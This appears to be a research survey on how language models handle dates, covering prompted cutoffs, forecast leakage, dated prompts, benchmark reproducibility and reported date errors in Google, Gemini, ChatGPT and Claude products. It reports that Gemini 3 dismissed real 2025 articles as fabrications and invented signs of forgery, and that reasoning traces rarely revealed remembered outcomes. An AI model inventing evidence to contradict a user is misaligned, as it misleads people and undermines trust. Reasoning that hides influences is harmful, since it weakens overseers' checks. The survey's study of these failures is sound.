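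*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three sets of questions to test whether a prompt can make a model answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. Factual questions ask directly about something that changed, such as who is president. Semantic questions ask for the meaning of a word, so with a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. Counterfactual questions depend on a later event that they don't mention. With a 2018 cutoff, the model should say the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

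DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the semantic ones and 19.2% of the counterfactual ones. Reasoning models did far better on the counterfactual questions: DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%. Success on the factual and counterfactual questions meant only that the model switched from one of two answer options to the other after the instruction.

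Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut GPT-4o's success on counterfactual questions from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the extra steps brought up events from after the cutoff. The change was negligible for gpt-oss-120b, which was trained to reason. Success rose to 66.4% for GPT-4o and 70.2% for gpt-oss-120b when the prompt asked the model to state its cutoff in one sentence and then recall some relevant facts with their years.

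These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. With the same basic instruction and the same "changed its answer" measure, GPT-4o scored 14.4% on counterfactual questions in the first study and 56.7% in the second. The second study kept only questions that every model had answered correctly without a cutoff.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff between zero and nine years before the event. On average, the model answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% with the two-step version. But the right answer was always "No", so a model that always said "No" would have scored 100%. The test needs matching questions about events from before the cutoff to show that the model is using the date.

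A prompted cutoff is meant to stop a model from repeating the latest fact, but it only partly works. It also requires the model to pretend not to know about later events, which real users seldom need. To leave out the pandemic, for example, a model has to recall it and place it after the cutoff. This is a task about time, but it differs from the one a forecaster faces.

### Forecasts of events the model has already seen

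*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pretence is good enough for forecasting. The researchers gave nine models yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Of these questions, 201 had been settled before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The models answered with a probability p, and the researchers computed the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

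The instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap between the two groups of questions. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for geopolitics, where the events had received far more coverage. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification of the accession, which took place in March of that year.

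The later questions could simply have been harder, but Li and colleagues have two good arguments against this. Metaculus users scored almost the same on both groups in the first two weeks of each question (0.232 and 0.243). And on questions from late 2024 that fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two were about equally good on questions that neither could have seen.

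The gap was larger for the three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) than for the other six, at 0.086 against 0.064. With only three models, this is weak evidence that training in reasoning causes the leak, and they may just remember more outcomes. A check of their written reasoning found no reference to later facts in 98.8% of cases, so reading the reasoning is a poor way to detect leakage. The larger gap seems to conflict with the good results of reasoning models on the Tokyo question. However, switching between two options only requires the model to see which answer the tester wants, whereas a remembered outcome can influence a forecast without any visible sign.

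Questions settled after the cutoff are safer, if the stated cutoff is right. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that developers don't publish cutoff dates for this purpose and that later data, such as user feedback, can get into a model. They found signs that the actual cutoff can be a few months after the stated one. A system prompt can also reveal later information.

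Search adds another source of leaks, because the model can look up the outcome and copy it. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, let Kimi K2.5 search the web while it forecast events that were settled between June 2025 and March 2026. In a sample of 200 runs with ordinary search, only 7.0% were free of later information. The researchers then limited the search to pages published at least three days before each question was settled and dropped any page without a readable date, which raised the share to 88.5%. In the other 23 runs, a page with an early enough publication date still described later events.

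Accuracy fell by roughly 5% to 25%, depending on the type of question, when the search had a date limit. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of shortcuts, but some of it may come from the filter discarding undated pages, many of which a forecaster could have read at the time. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) helps interpret such losses by comparing tasks. In its tests on stock rankings, basketball salaries and legal questions, tasks that depended more on later information lost more accuracy under a strict cutoff.

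## Experiments that change only a date in the prompt

A search tool that filters out pages published after a cutoff relies on a single date for each page. But the pages a model receives often have several dates, and the software around the model may add the date of the conversation. Three papers from autumn 2026 measure the effect of such dates by changing them and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

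### Two versions of one page

Oh and colleagues put an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page in the prompt, then asked about a date when the newer version was already online. The prompt included that date and, for each version, a revision timestamp (when somebody saved it) and a collection date (when a program downloaded it).

To answer correctly, a model should use the newest version whose revision timestamp is no later than the question date and ignore the collection dates. Web-crawling services such as Diffbot and Firecrawl return collection dates with their pages, but Oh and colleagues did not measure how often those dates end up in a prompt.

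The experiment swaps the collection dates of the two versions. Here is the Harris question as of 16 July 2025:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team in the information box | Columbus | Boston |
| Revision timestamp | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection date, first arrangement | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date, second arrangement | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

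Boston is the right answer in both arrangements. The instructions explained what the two dates on each page meant and warned that a download can happen after a revision.

The test used 595 pages from DynaQuest and showed the two versions of each page in both orders. When the older version's collection date was the question date, Qwen2.5-72B's exact match fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Phi-4's, a smaller Microsoft model, fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. All five open-weight models lost between 37.6 and 51.4 points. Matches with the older answer rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points, so most of the lost answers became stale ones, like "Columbus" for Harris.

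### Why the models pick the old page

A model could reasonably trust a page collected on the question date, because a live page fetched that day would show its content as of that day. To test this, Oh and colleagues added a statement that both texts were archived versions and that fetching an old version later doesn't update it. The models still lost 42.2 to 57.8 points. When told directly not to use the collection date to choose between versions, they lost 37.9 to 50.8 points.

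The models might also have preferred the page that was downloaded first. In the main experiment, the page with the question date was always the earlier download, because the other page had the next day's date. On 497 pages, the researchers gave the other page the previous day's date instead, which reversed the order. The loss shrank in some models but was still at least 29 points in all five.

The swap still lowered scores by 31.6 to 53.1 points when the question date was written as "July 16, 2025" and the collection dates stayed in the form "2025-07-16", so the effect doesn't require the dates to be identical strings. Memory isn't the cause either, since the swap lowered every model's score by more than 90 points on the 128 invented records, which describe changes such as a new headquarters.

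The table gives the loss in exact match, in points, when the older version receives the question date.

| Model | 595 Wikipedia pages | Other date is the day before (497 pages) | Told to ignore collection dates (128 pages) | Invented records (128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 95.7 |
| Phi-4 | 47.3 | 29.0 | 43.0 | 94.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 51.4 | 39.6 | 47.3 | 94.1 |
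| Qwen3.5-35B | 37.6 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.8 | 32.2 | 50.8 | 92.2 |

The loss may be larger on invented records because they are short and give only the current state. A real information box often contains other clues. For example, the newer Harris page lists Columbus among his former teams. Oh and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The simplest remaining explanation is that these models favour pages with a collection date on or near the question date. When the two collection dates were one day and seven days after the question date, four of the five models lost 28 to 39 points if the older version had the closer date, while Qwen2.5-7B was unaffected. When both dates were months after the question date, swapping them made little difference.

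So the effect is mainly a risk for questions about today. Suppose a search tool saved a page yesterday and fetches an older version of it from a mirror site today. The older version then has today's date, which is also the question date. The experiment imitates this situation but doesn't show how often it occurs, so the losses are not error rates for real search systems.

Oh and colleagues also tested a more ordinary case, in which both versions showed their actual download date, 11 October 2026. Scores were 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than with no collection date in the prompt, and the difference was statistically clear in three of the five models. Part of the loss seems to come from the extra field itself, because filling it with "unknown" lowered scores by 1.2 to 8.6 points.

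### When the date gives away the answer

Matching dates can also make a model look better than it is. Without the second arrangement, Qwen2.5-72B's 77.1% could be mistaken for good reasoning about time. A tester could easily cause this by accident, for example by recording the question date as the collection date of the page that answers it. When Oh and colleagues gave each version the date of its own question, accuracy on questions about the earlier date was 13.5 to 24.8 points higher than with no collection dates. A model can pass the two-date Harris test by matching the question date to a collection date, without using the revision timestamps.

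Software can also select the page for the model by keeping only the latest version saved on or before the question date. This raised accuracy on questions about the earlier date by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with showing both versions. Such filtering is a good idea in a product, although it can discard later corrections to a page. It doesn't suit a test of temporal reasoning, because the software uses the date to choose the version and the model doesn't have to.

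### Reasoning and the strongest models

The five models answered without reasoning first. Turning reasoning on for Qwen3.5-35B, with the same sampling settings, cut its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points on 128 pages. But reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. Of the other reasoning models, Ministral 3 14B lost 13.1 points and Nemotron 3 Nano lost 51.8, about as much as the worst model without reasoning.

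GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were barely affected. The table shows exact match in percent.

| Model and effort setting | Wikipedia, newer version has the question date | Wikipedia, older version has it | Invented, newer has it | Invented, older has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 67.6 | 66.4 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 66.4 | 65.6 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 74.6 | 74.2 | 100 | 100 |
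| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 71.5 | 69.1 | 100 | 85.9 |

Prior knowledge of the answers doesn't explain why these models ignored the collection dates. The losses were still at most 2.5 points on pages whose question the model had failed to answer without documents, and no model could have learned the invented facts beforehand.

Only Claude at low effort lost much accuracy, mostly because of the scoring. Of its 256 responses to invented records in the harder arrangement, 220 matched the new answer exactly, 14 contained it with extra words, 21 mentioned both the old and new answers, and one gave only the old answer. Exact match counts the 14 as wrong, although they contain the right answer and not the old one.

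Both models always reason to some extent, so the experiment can't show whether their robustness comes from reasoning or from general ability. Each setting also had only one run. Still, the contrast with the smaller models is large, and the warning about collection dates applies mostly to open-weight models like the five in the main experiment.

### Dates that software adds to the system prompt

Someone chooses to include a document and its collection date in a prompt, but the chat template or the company running the model often adds the system-prompt date automatically.

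The example prompt in Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 starts with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and a current date of 23 July 2024. OpenAI's (2025) message format for its open gpt-oss models also has a line for each. Template authors can get the date from the computer's clock using a function that Hugging Face's *Template writing* describes as useful for system messages.

The inserted date can be wrong. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, rstaruch asked about the date lines in a Llama model's prompt, and Meta's account replied that the model uses the current date unless the user overrides it. Another user wrote that it was November and the prompt still had the date 26 July 2024. According to *The Date You Didn't Set*, this probably happened because the Llama 3.2 template falls back on that date when the installed software is too old to have the clock function. The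 Llama 3.1 template uses that date by default. Two groups can therefore run the same Llama model on the same day with different dates in the prompt.

When an update added the date lines to Llama 3.1's template, users replying to yuchenlin in the thread *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default* complained that a prefix they hadn't asked for was causing them trouble. In another thread, *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, chrisjcundy asked how to turn the date off because it made the outputs depend on the day.

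### The same questions on every day of 2024

*Dating the Model* (September 2026) measured how much changing the date in a prompt affects a model's answers when the questions don't depend on the date. The researchers gave nine open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, the line "Current date:" followed by a date, and repeated each test for every day of 2024. The tests covered multiple-choice exams, school mathematics, programming and translation, and the researchers used a language model to check that none of the questions depended on time. Repeating a run with the same date gave identical output, so any difference came from the date.

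For each model and test, the researchers reported the gap in scores between the best and worst days of the year. The translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Task | Average gap over nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science, multiple choice | 1.5 points | 2.5 |
| MMLU | Exam questions, multiple choice | 2.3 | 3.5 |
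| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics, step by step | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| WMT, English to Czech | Translation | 1.9 BLEU | 2.8 BLEU |

Gaps were larger on the mathematics and programming tests than on the multiple-choice tests. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers read off the model's probability for each option, so the date could affect only one step. In a long solution, the date can change an early word, which may change everything after it. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score varied more from day to day when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Putting five worked examples in the prompt reduced the average multiple-choice gap only from 2.5 points to 2.3.

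The date mostly affected questions the model was unsure about. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to answers that changed with the date. Low probability doesn't always identify unstable answers, because Gemma 3 4B gave an average probability of 89% even to the answers that changed.

No date was good for every model. Scores showed no consistent trend over the year, and a day that raised one model's score was no more likely than chance to raise another's. With the prompt dated 26 June 2024, Qwen3-Next ranked first on MMLU and GPT-OSS 120B second, and changing the date to 27 June swapped their places. With no date in the prompt, Qwen3-Next scored 82.6% and GPT-OSS 120B scored 83.3%, so they were already nearly tied.

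The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 from 3 to 9 December 2025. They left the system prompt empty and turned reasoning off, and OpenAI's servers added the date. Over the week, scores varied by up to 4 points on GPQA, or about eight of its 198 questions. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score, so random variation is an unlikely cause. But the researchers couldn't set the date, and something else on OpenAI's servers may have changed during the week, so this is weaker evidence than the results from the open models.

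### Answers that flip while the score stays put

A score can hide many changes in individual answers. Compare two runs of n questions that differ only in the date. Let a be the number of questions answered correctly in the first run and incorrectly in the second, and b the number that changed the other way. Then

share of flipped answers = (a + b) / n

change in score = |a − b| / n

If a and b are equal, the score doesn't move, however many answers flip.

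*The Date You Didn't Set* (November 2026) reports both quantities for six open models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on GSM8K, HumanEval, four subjects from MMLU, and IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions about its form. The researchers used 96 questions from each of the four tests and nine dates from 2024 to 2026 (a fixed baseline and eight random ones), and compared every pair of dates.

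Across the 24 combinations of model and test, a median of 6.6% of answers flipped between two dates, while the score changed by a median of 2.3 points. With 96 questions, that is about six flipped answers and a net change of about two correct answers. The highest flip rate was 23.7%. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, flipped 20.5% of its HumanEval answers, but its score changed by only 3.5 points.

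This is about what chance would produce. If six answers flip and each is equally likely to become right or wrong, the average size of the net change is 1.9 answers, or 2.0 points. The date therefore seems to change uncertain answers at random, which fits the finding in *Dating the Model* that no date is consistently better.

The next table gives percentages averaged over the four tests. The middle columns compare changing the date by one day with changing the batch size, the number of questions the computer processes together.

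| Model | Flips, two dates from 2024–2026 | Flips, consecutive days | Flips, batch size 32 to 8 | Answer text not identical, two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 68 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 68 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 81 |

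Moving the date by one day flipped a median of 4.3% of answers, about the same as changing the batch size (4.2%). The two Llama models flipped more answers when the dates were more than a day apart, and their output depended mainly on the month. For the other models, the distance between the dates had little effect.

The wording of answers changed much more often than their correctness, and between 38% and 81% of answers differed between two dates. These differences can matter when a language model grades the answers. When GPT-5.4 compared a model's IFEval answers from two dates, it consistently preferred one in 61% to 73% of the cases where both answers were complete and different. It picked neither when the two answers were copies of each other.

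### How big the effect is

*Dating the Model* reports a 14-point gap and *The Date You Didn't Set* reports a 2-point change, but the two figures largely describe the same effect. The 14-point gap is between the best and worst of 365 days, and it grows as a tester adds more days. The 2-point change is the typical difference between two days picked at random, as when someone runs a test in March and again in June.

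Llama 3.1 8B's daily MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 0.78% of their mean, or about 0.5 points at an accuracy of 67%. If the daily scores follow a bell curve, the average difference between two random days would be about 0.6 points (2/√π ≈ 1.13 standard deviations). The gap between the best and worst days was 2.1 points, more than three times as large.

*The Date You Didn't Set* shows the same contrast directly. The average difference between two dates had a median of 2.3 points, and the largest difference between any two of the 14 or 15 dates had a median of 6.2. The researchers had picked six of those dates because they changed the output a lot.

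Small test sets also make the gaps larger. *Dating the Model* lists 1,319 questions for GSM8K, but eight of the nine gaps it reports for that test are whole multiples of 1/132, so the researchers probably ran only about a tenth of the questions. Similarly, seven of the nine MMLU gaps are multiples of 1/285, although the full set has 14,042 questions.

Random flips partly cancel, so the score changes by fewer percentage points on a larger test. If k answers flip in random directions, the net change is about √(2k/π) answers. If 6.6% of 1,319 answers flip, k is 87 and the net change is about 7 answers, or 0.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for 96 questions. On the full GSM8K, the best-to-worst gaps would probably be about a third of the published size, but the share of answers that flip would not shrink.

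The date is also not unusually disruptive. *Dating the Model* compares several changes to a run of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, using the standard deviation of accuracy as a percentage of the mean:

| What changed | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Current date, every day of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt, six versions | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 0.61% |
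| Numerical precision | 0.52% |
| Graphics processor | 0.48% |

Replacing "You are a helpful assistant" with another bland sentence moved the score as much as changing the date. The researchers take this as evidence that models are sensitive to any change in the system prompt. They also claim that the date matters more than batch size and hardware, but this claim rests on small differences in one model. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, changing the batch size flipped as many answers as changing the date by one day.

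A dated system prompt is a problem mainly because the date can change overnight without anyone editing it, while the prompt's wording, the batch size and the hardware stay the same until somebody changes them.

### Pin, log and report

*The Date You Didn't Set* includes an audit of eleven widely used evaluation stacks, the software that runs a model on a test and computes the score. The eleven include EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM and OpenAI's simple-evals. None of them fixes the date by default or saves the inserted date as a field in its results. A few can save the full prompt, but usually only if the user turns that option on.

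A prompt can also include a fixed date by accident. In the logs of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the prompts for Llama 3.2 3B contain the fallback date 26 July 2024, although the run took place on 27 September.

The researchers screened 69 conference papers and kept the 16 that had run a model whose template inserts the current date. None of these states the date, though 13 name the type of graphics processor, which affects scores less than the date does according to *Dating the Model*, and 10 say how random the model's output was. The released code for three of the papers contains a path with a fixed date that the paper doesn't mention.

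The recommended practice has three parts:

1. Pin the date, so that every run uses the same one. In Llama's template, the tester can do this by passing a value called date_string. With other models, the tester may have to replace the system prompt or edit the template.
2. Log the date with every result, preferably by saving the complete prompt as the model received it.
3. Report the date in the paper, next to the random seed and the other settings.

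When the date and the rest of the setup were fixed, the researchers' reruns reproduced every answer exactly. *Dating the Model* gives slightly different advice, to remove the date from the template if possible and pin it otherwise. Scores without a date fell within the range of scores with one, so either method should work for tests unrelated to time.

Pinning the date makes a result repeatable, but the score may not be typical of other dates. Two models a point apart may rank in the opposite order on another date. If the difference matters, testers should run several dates and report the average and the spread. Nine dates were enough for the comparisons in *The Date You Didn't Set*, which takes far fewer runs than testing a whole year.

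### Two dates in one timestamped test

Tests with a query timestamp need more care because the hidden date can conflict with the one the tester chose. None of the questions in the two system-prompt experiments depended on time, so the experiments don't show how often a hidden date changes the answer to a question like the one about Harris. The effect on such questions can be far bigger than a few percent, as it was for Muse-Glimmer in the Vietnamese test.

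The hidden date can lead a tester to mark a correct answer wrong. For example, a tester might ask the undated Harris question in December 2026, with Boston as the reference answer, while the template defaults to 26 July 2024. Harris was still in Montreal on that date, so a model that uses the date it was given should answer "Montreal".

The best setting for the system-prompt date depends on how the test gives the time:

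| How the question gives the time | What the hidden date does | Sensible setting |
|---|---|---|
| No date in the question | Serves as the query timestamp | The day for which the reference answer is correct |
| "As of" and a date | Should have no effect | One fixed date for all runs, later than every date in the questions |
| An opening sentence such as "Today is Wednesday, July 16, 2025" | Competes as a second "today" | The same day as in the sentence |

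When a question includes an "as of" date, keeping the hidden system-prompt date the same in every run means that only the question's date changes between the two halves of a two-date test. Removing the system-prompt date, as *Dating the Model* recommends, also works for these questions. It is a poor choice for undated questions, because the model would have to guess the current date.

Random flips can also make small differences hard to interpret. If changing the date flips 6.6% of answers at random on a 500-question test, accuracy moves up or down by about 0.9 points on average. GPT-4 gained about that much from FreshPrompt's date order. GPT-4 may have been steadier than these small models, but a difference of that size from one run is weak evidence of a real effect.

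A two-date test is less vulnerable to random changes in a model's answers, since such a change would rarely turn "Columbus" into "Boston" on the right date. Random changes are more likely to make a model fail by accident. Testers can estimate how often they occur by including facts that stay true on both dates and counting how many of those answers change.

The log should include two more dates. If a language model grades the answers, it may have its own hidden date, which could affect whether it accepts an old team as the reference. If the prompt contains fetched pages, the tester should save their collection dates and rerun a sample with those dates swapped, a check that Oh and colleagues suggest. If the answers change, the model is using a date that should be irrelevant.

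Testers can't pin the date when a company adds it on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1. They can still put "as of 16 July 2025" in the question and record the day of the run, but nobody can repeat that run exactly on a later day, because the server will insert a different date.

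## Date errors reported in deployed systems

People who use a chatbot or search engine through the company's own website depend on the date the company gives the model, and they usually can't see that date. Since 2025, journalists and users have reported several cases in which these products got the year wrong. Four causes are plausible. The software may have given the model no date or an old one, the model may have had the right date but not accepted it, a fetched page may have misled the model, or the model may have calculated wrongly from the right date.

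### "Is it 2025?"

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (28 May 2025) reports that a Reddit user asked Google "Is it 2025?" and the Overview replied that it was 2024, though it gave the correct day and month. The reporter tried the question and got the same wrong year. "What year is it?" produced no Overview, only an ordinary result with "2025" in it.

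The next day, Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025) collected more examples. For "Is it Tuesday?", the Overview gave the correct date, 29 May, but called it a Wednesday instead of a Thursday. In 2024, 29 May was a Wednesday, so a mistake about the year would also explain the wrong weekday. The errors weren't consistent, though. The Overview for "Is it Friday?" correctly put Friday on the following day, and one answer to "Is it 2025?" was that it both was and wasn't.

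The model probably received at least part of the date, because it would be unlikely to get the day and month right otherwise. One answer cited "a calendar" for giving the year as 2024. The model could have fetched a calendar page for 2024, or it could have seen the full date and replaced the year with the one it assumed. Either would explain why the day and month were correct but the weekday was wrong. The links under the answers don't show which happened, because one of them led to Google's homepage, which doesn't show the day.

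Google told Android Authority that it was "actively working on an update to address this type of issue", but Futurism's *What Year Is It?* (2025) notes that it didn't reveal the cause. By 30 May the Overview gave the right year, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025). But Schwartz (2025), in *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes*, still got 2024 about a tenth of the time. The two reports are compatible, because if one answer in ten is wrong, somebody who asks five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing only right answers.

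The correct answers Schwartz received attributed the year to "the provided information", although he hadn't provided any. He took this as a sign of a manual fix. Google may have added the date to the prompt, though nobody outside the company can check this. If it did, the model gave the remaining wrong answers even though its prompt contained the right year.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day early and that it denied the year was 2025. According to his account, quoted in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he showed the model articles and images from 2025, and it called them AI-generated fakes and pointed out details that supposedly gave them away. He then noticed that he had left the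 search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

The training data went only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025), so the model knew nothing about 2025. But a model can know nothing about a year and still accept that the year has come. Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with a "stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, the model was following its instructions when it used that date instead of the one a user gave. A Llama model whose template defaults to an old date would have the same problem. If the prompt contained no date, the model could rely only on its training. In either case, the model was wrong to invent evidence of forgery.

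The same review describes a case where the software did supply the right date. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue, and the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model treated that date as being in the future and the newsletter as fiction set in 2025. The edits it returned gave no hint of this, so a tester who scored only the output would have missed the error.

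GPT-5.5 did the reverse in the Vietnamese test, stating the correct date but answering from the old map. In both cases the model received the date, but the date did not determine which year the model treated as the present. Similarly, in the probes, the year a small model stated differed from the year its grammar implied.

Search helped Karpathy, but another user, quoted in the review as Williawa, found that Gemini treated the date as suspect in a substantial fraction of sessions in Cursor, a code editor, and sometimes treated the search results as suspect too. These are individual accounts, and Blair saw only a summary of the reasoning produced by Google's software.

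### "Is 2027 next year?"

In the first week of January 2026, an X user posted a screenshot of an Overview that answered the question of whether 2027 is next year with "No, 2027 is not next year. 2026 is next year." Firstpost's *'2026 is next year'* (2026) reports that the Overview also gave the current year as 2025. The answer would have been correct in 2025, so the mistake was the current year, not the arithmetic.

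About a week later, the same product made a different mistake. Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, got an Overview that correctly gave the current year as 2026 but miscalculated from it. It placed 2027 two years away, then listed 2028 as next year and 2027 as the year after that. A log that recorded only the word "No" from each answer would not distinguish this error from the earlier one.

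Landymore also tried three chatbots:

| System | First reply | Rest of the response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (free version of 5.2) | No | Gave the year as 2026 and corrected itself to yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Gave the date as 15 January 2026 and corrected itself to yes |
| Gemini 3 | Right | No correction needed |

Claude's response is the most informative because it shows the steps. Claude first wrote that 2027 was not next year, then immediately gave the correct date and calculated that next year would be 2027. So the software had supplied the date, and the model had used it and done the arithmetic correctly. The only error was the opening word, which the model wrote before working out the answer.

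One likely explanation is that the model had memorized the answer "No". That answer was correct on every date before 1 January 2026, and nearly all of the model's training text comes from that time. By January it was out of date, and the model then corrected it by reasoning from the date. This is a guess, but it fits the TDBench result in which GPT-4 got the dates right more often than the answers.

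Whether these responses count as failures depends on the scoring rule. Both chatbots are wrong under an exact match on the first word. Their responses would probably pass under FreshQA's Relaxed score but would fail under its Strict score.

The Overviews error came back later in 2026. AIChief's *Google AI's Temporal Glitch* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, describes Overviews that sometimes still put 2027 two years away and cited old Instagram and Reddit posts mocking that mistake. This is the best sign in any of these cases that fetched pages played a part, but it is second-hand. Such posts also can't explain the January answers, since nobody had mocked the mistake yet. A model might also reach the wrong answer by itself and then cite whatever page the search returned. In a controlled test by Zhou and colleagues, an agent took "this month" from a date in its search results, which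 is clearer evidence that fetched pages can cause date errors.

### What developers tell their models about the date

In *System Prompts*, Anthropic publishes some of the instructions that its chat products give to Claude. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, has a placeholder that the software replaces with the current date and time. The prompt also gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of January 2026 and tells it to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the current date.

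That instruction separates the two dates that got mixed up in the incidents. The model has to treat the system-prompt date as the present and its own knowledge as possibly old. For officeholders and similar facts, it should give the latest information it has and say that this may be out of date. If asked about Harris, it would ideally say "Boston, as of January 2026".

The same prompt tells Claude to use a tool, such as search, to fill in missing information before it asks the user. This general rule about unclear requests doesn't mention dates, but it applies to an undated question about a changing fact. A model may not recognise that such a question needs a search, and looking something up may not be enough, as with GPT-6 Luna's clock checks in the Vietnamese test.

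Developers also write individual facts into the prompt. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the older prompt stated who was president of the United States and when he was inaugurated. By his account, Opus 4.6 would otherwise have denied this, because its training ended too early and its training data included Donald Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

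Information in a prompt can also go out of date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, describes Anthropic's suspension of two other models in June 2026, after Opus 5's training cutoff. It tells Claude not to deny the suspension, to check for newer information when it can search, and otherwise to send the user to Anthropic's website. This is a sensible way to handle one event, but a prompt can't list everything that has changed since a cutoff.

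Willison notes that the published text leaves out the tool descriptions, where a developer would naturally put detailed advice on when to search. In October 2026 Anthropic's *System prompts* page still gave the current date as an example of what the prompt provides. The November version mentions current models and products instead, and states that the published text applies to some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search use other versions, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Despite the change of wording, Claude may still receive the date, possibly from a part that Anthropic keeps private.

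None of these prompts applies to the API, which programs, including most benchmarks, use to call the model. A tester who sends Claude an undated question through the API has to supply the date, and the result may differ from what users see in the app. Testers have even less information about Google's Overviews. Willison wrote in April 2026 that no major AI lab besides Anthropic published the prompts of its chat products.

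### From an incident to an error rate

These cases show that the failures occur in products that millions of people use. Reporters reproduced the May and January errors themselves, and Google acknowledged the May one. Screenshots alone are poor evidence. When Overviews were new, Google (2024) complained of a very large number of faked screenshots. Karpathy's case depends on his own account, though he has no obvious reason to invent it.

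They don't establish how often the failures occur. If a system errs with probability p and n people ask the question, the chance that at least one of them sees the error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error has a 0.1% chance of appearing and 10,000 people each ask once, about ten will see it on average, and the chance that nobody does is below 0.01%. A widely shared screenshot is therefore compatible with an error rate of one in a thousand or one in two. Schwartz's "around a tenth" is the only estimate of the error rate for any of these incidents, and he doesn't say how many times he tried.

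A sampled test can measure the rate of date errors only if it includes questions whose answers depend on the date. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, reports that the startup Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches and found the Overviews accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. The improvement is real, but it is almost no evidence about date errors, because the questions came from SimpleQA, whose makers chose questions with answers that don't change. The share of errors that Zhou and colleagues attributed to dates is a closer measure. They ran their test in the same January as the 2027 errors, though their questions were much harder than asking what year it is.

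The reported cases are most useful as sources of test questions. The answer to "Is 2027 next year?" is "yes" only during 2026, so a model that always says "no" is right on every other date. A tester with API access could ask the question many times with each of two system-prompt dates, 31 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Leaving the date out would show what the model assumes by default, and adding a page from 2024 to the prompt would show how easily old pages mislead it. Asking for the current year in the same response would show whether an error came from a wrong year or a wrong calculation. The journalists couldn't run these tests because they didn't control the date that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic supplied.
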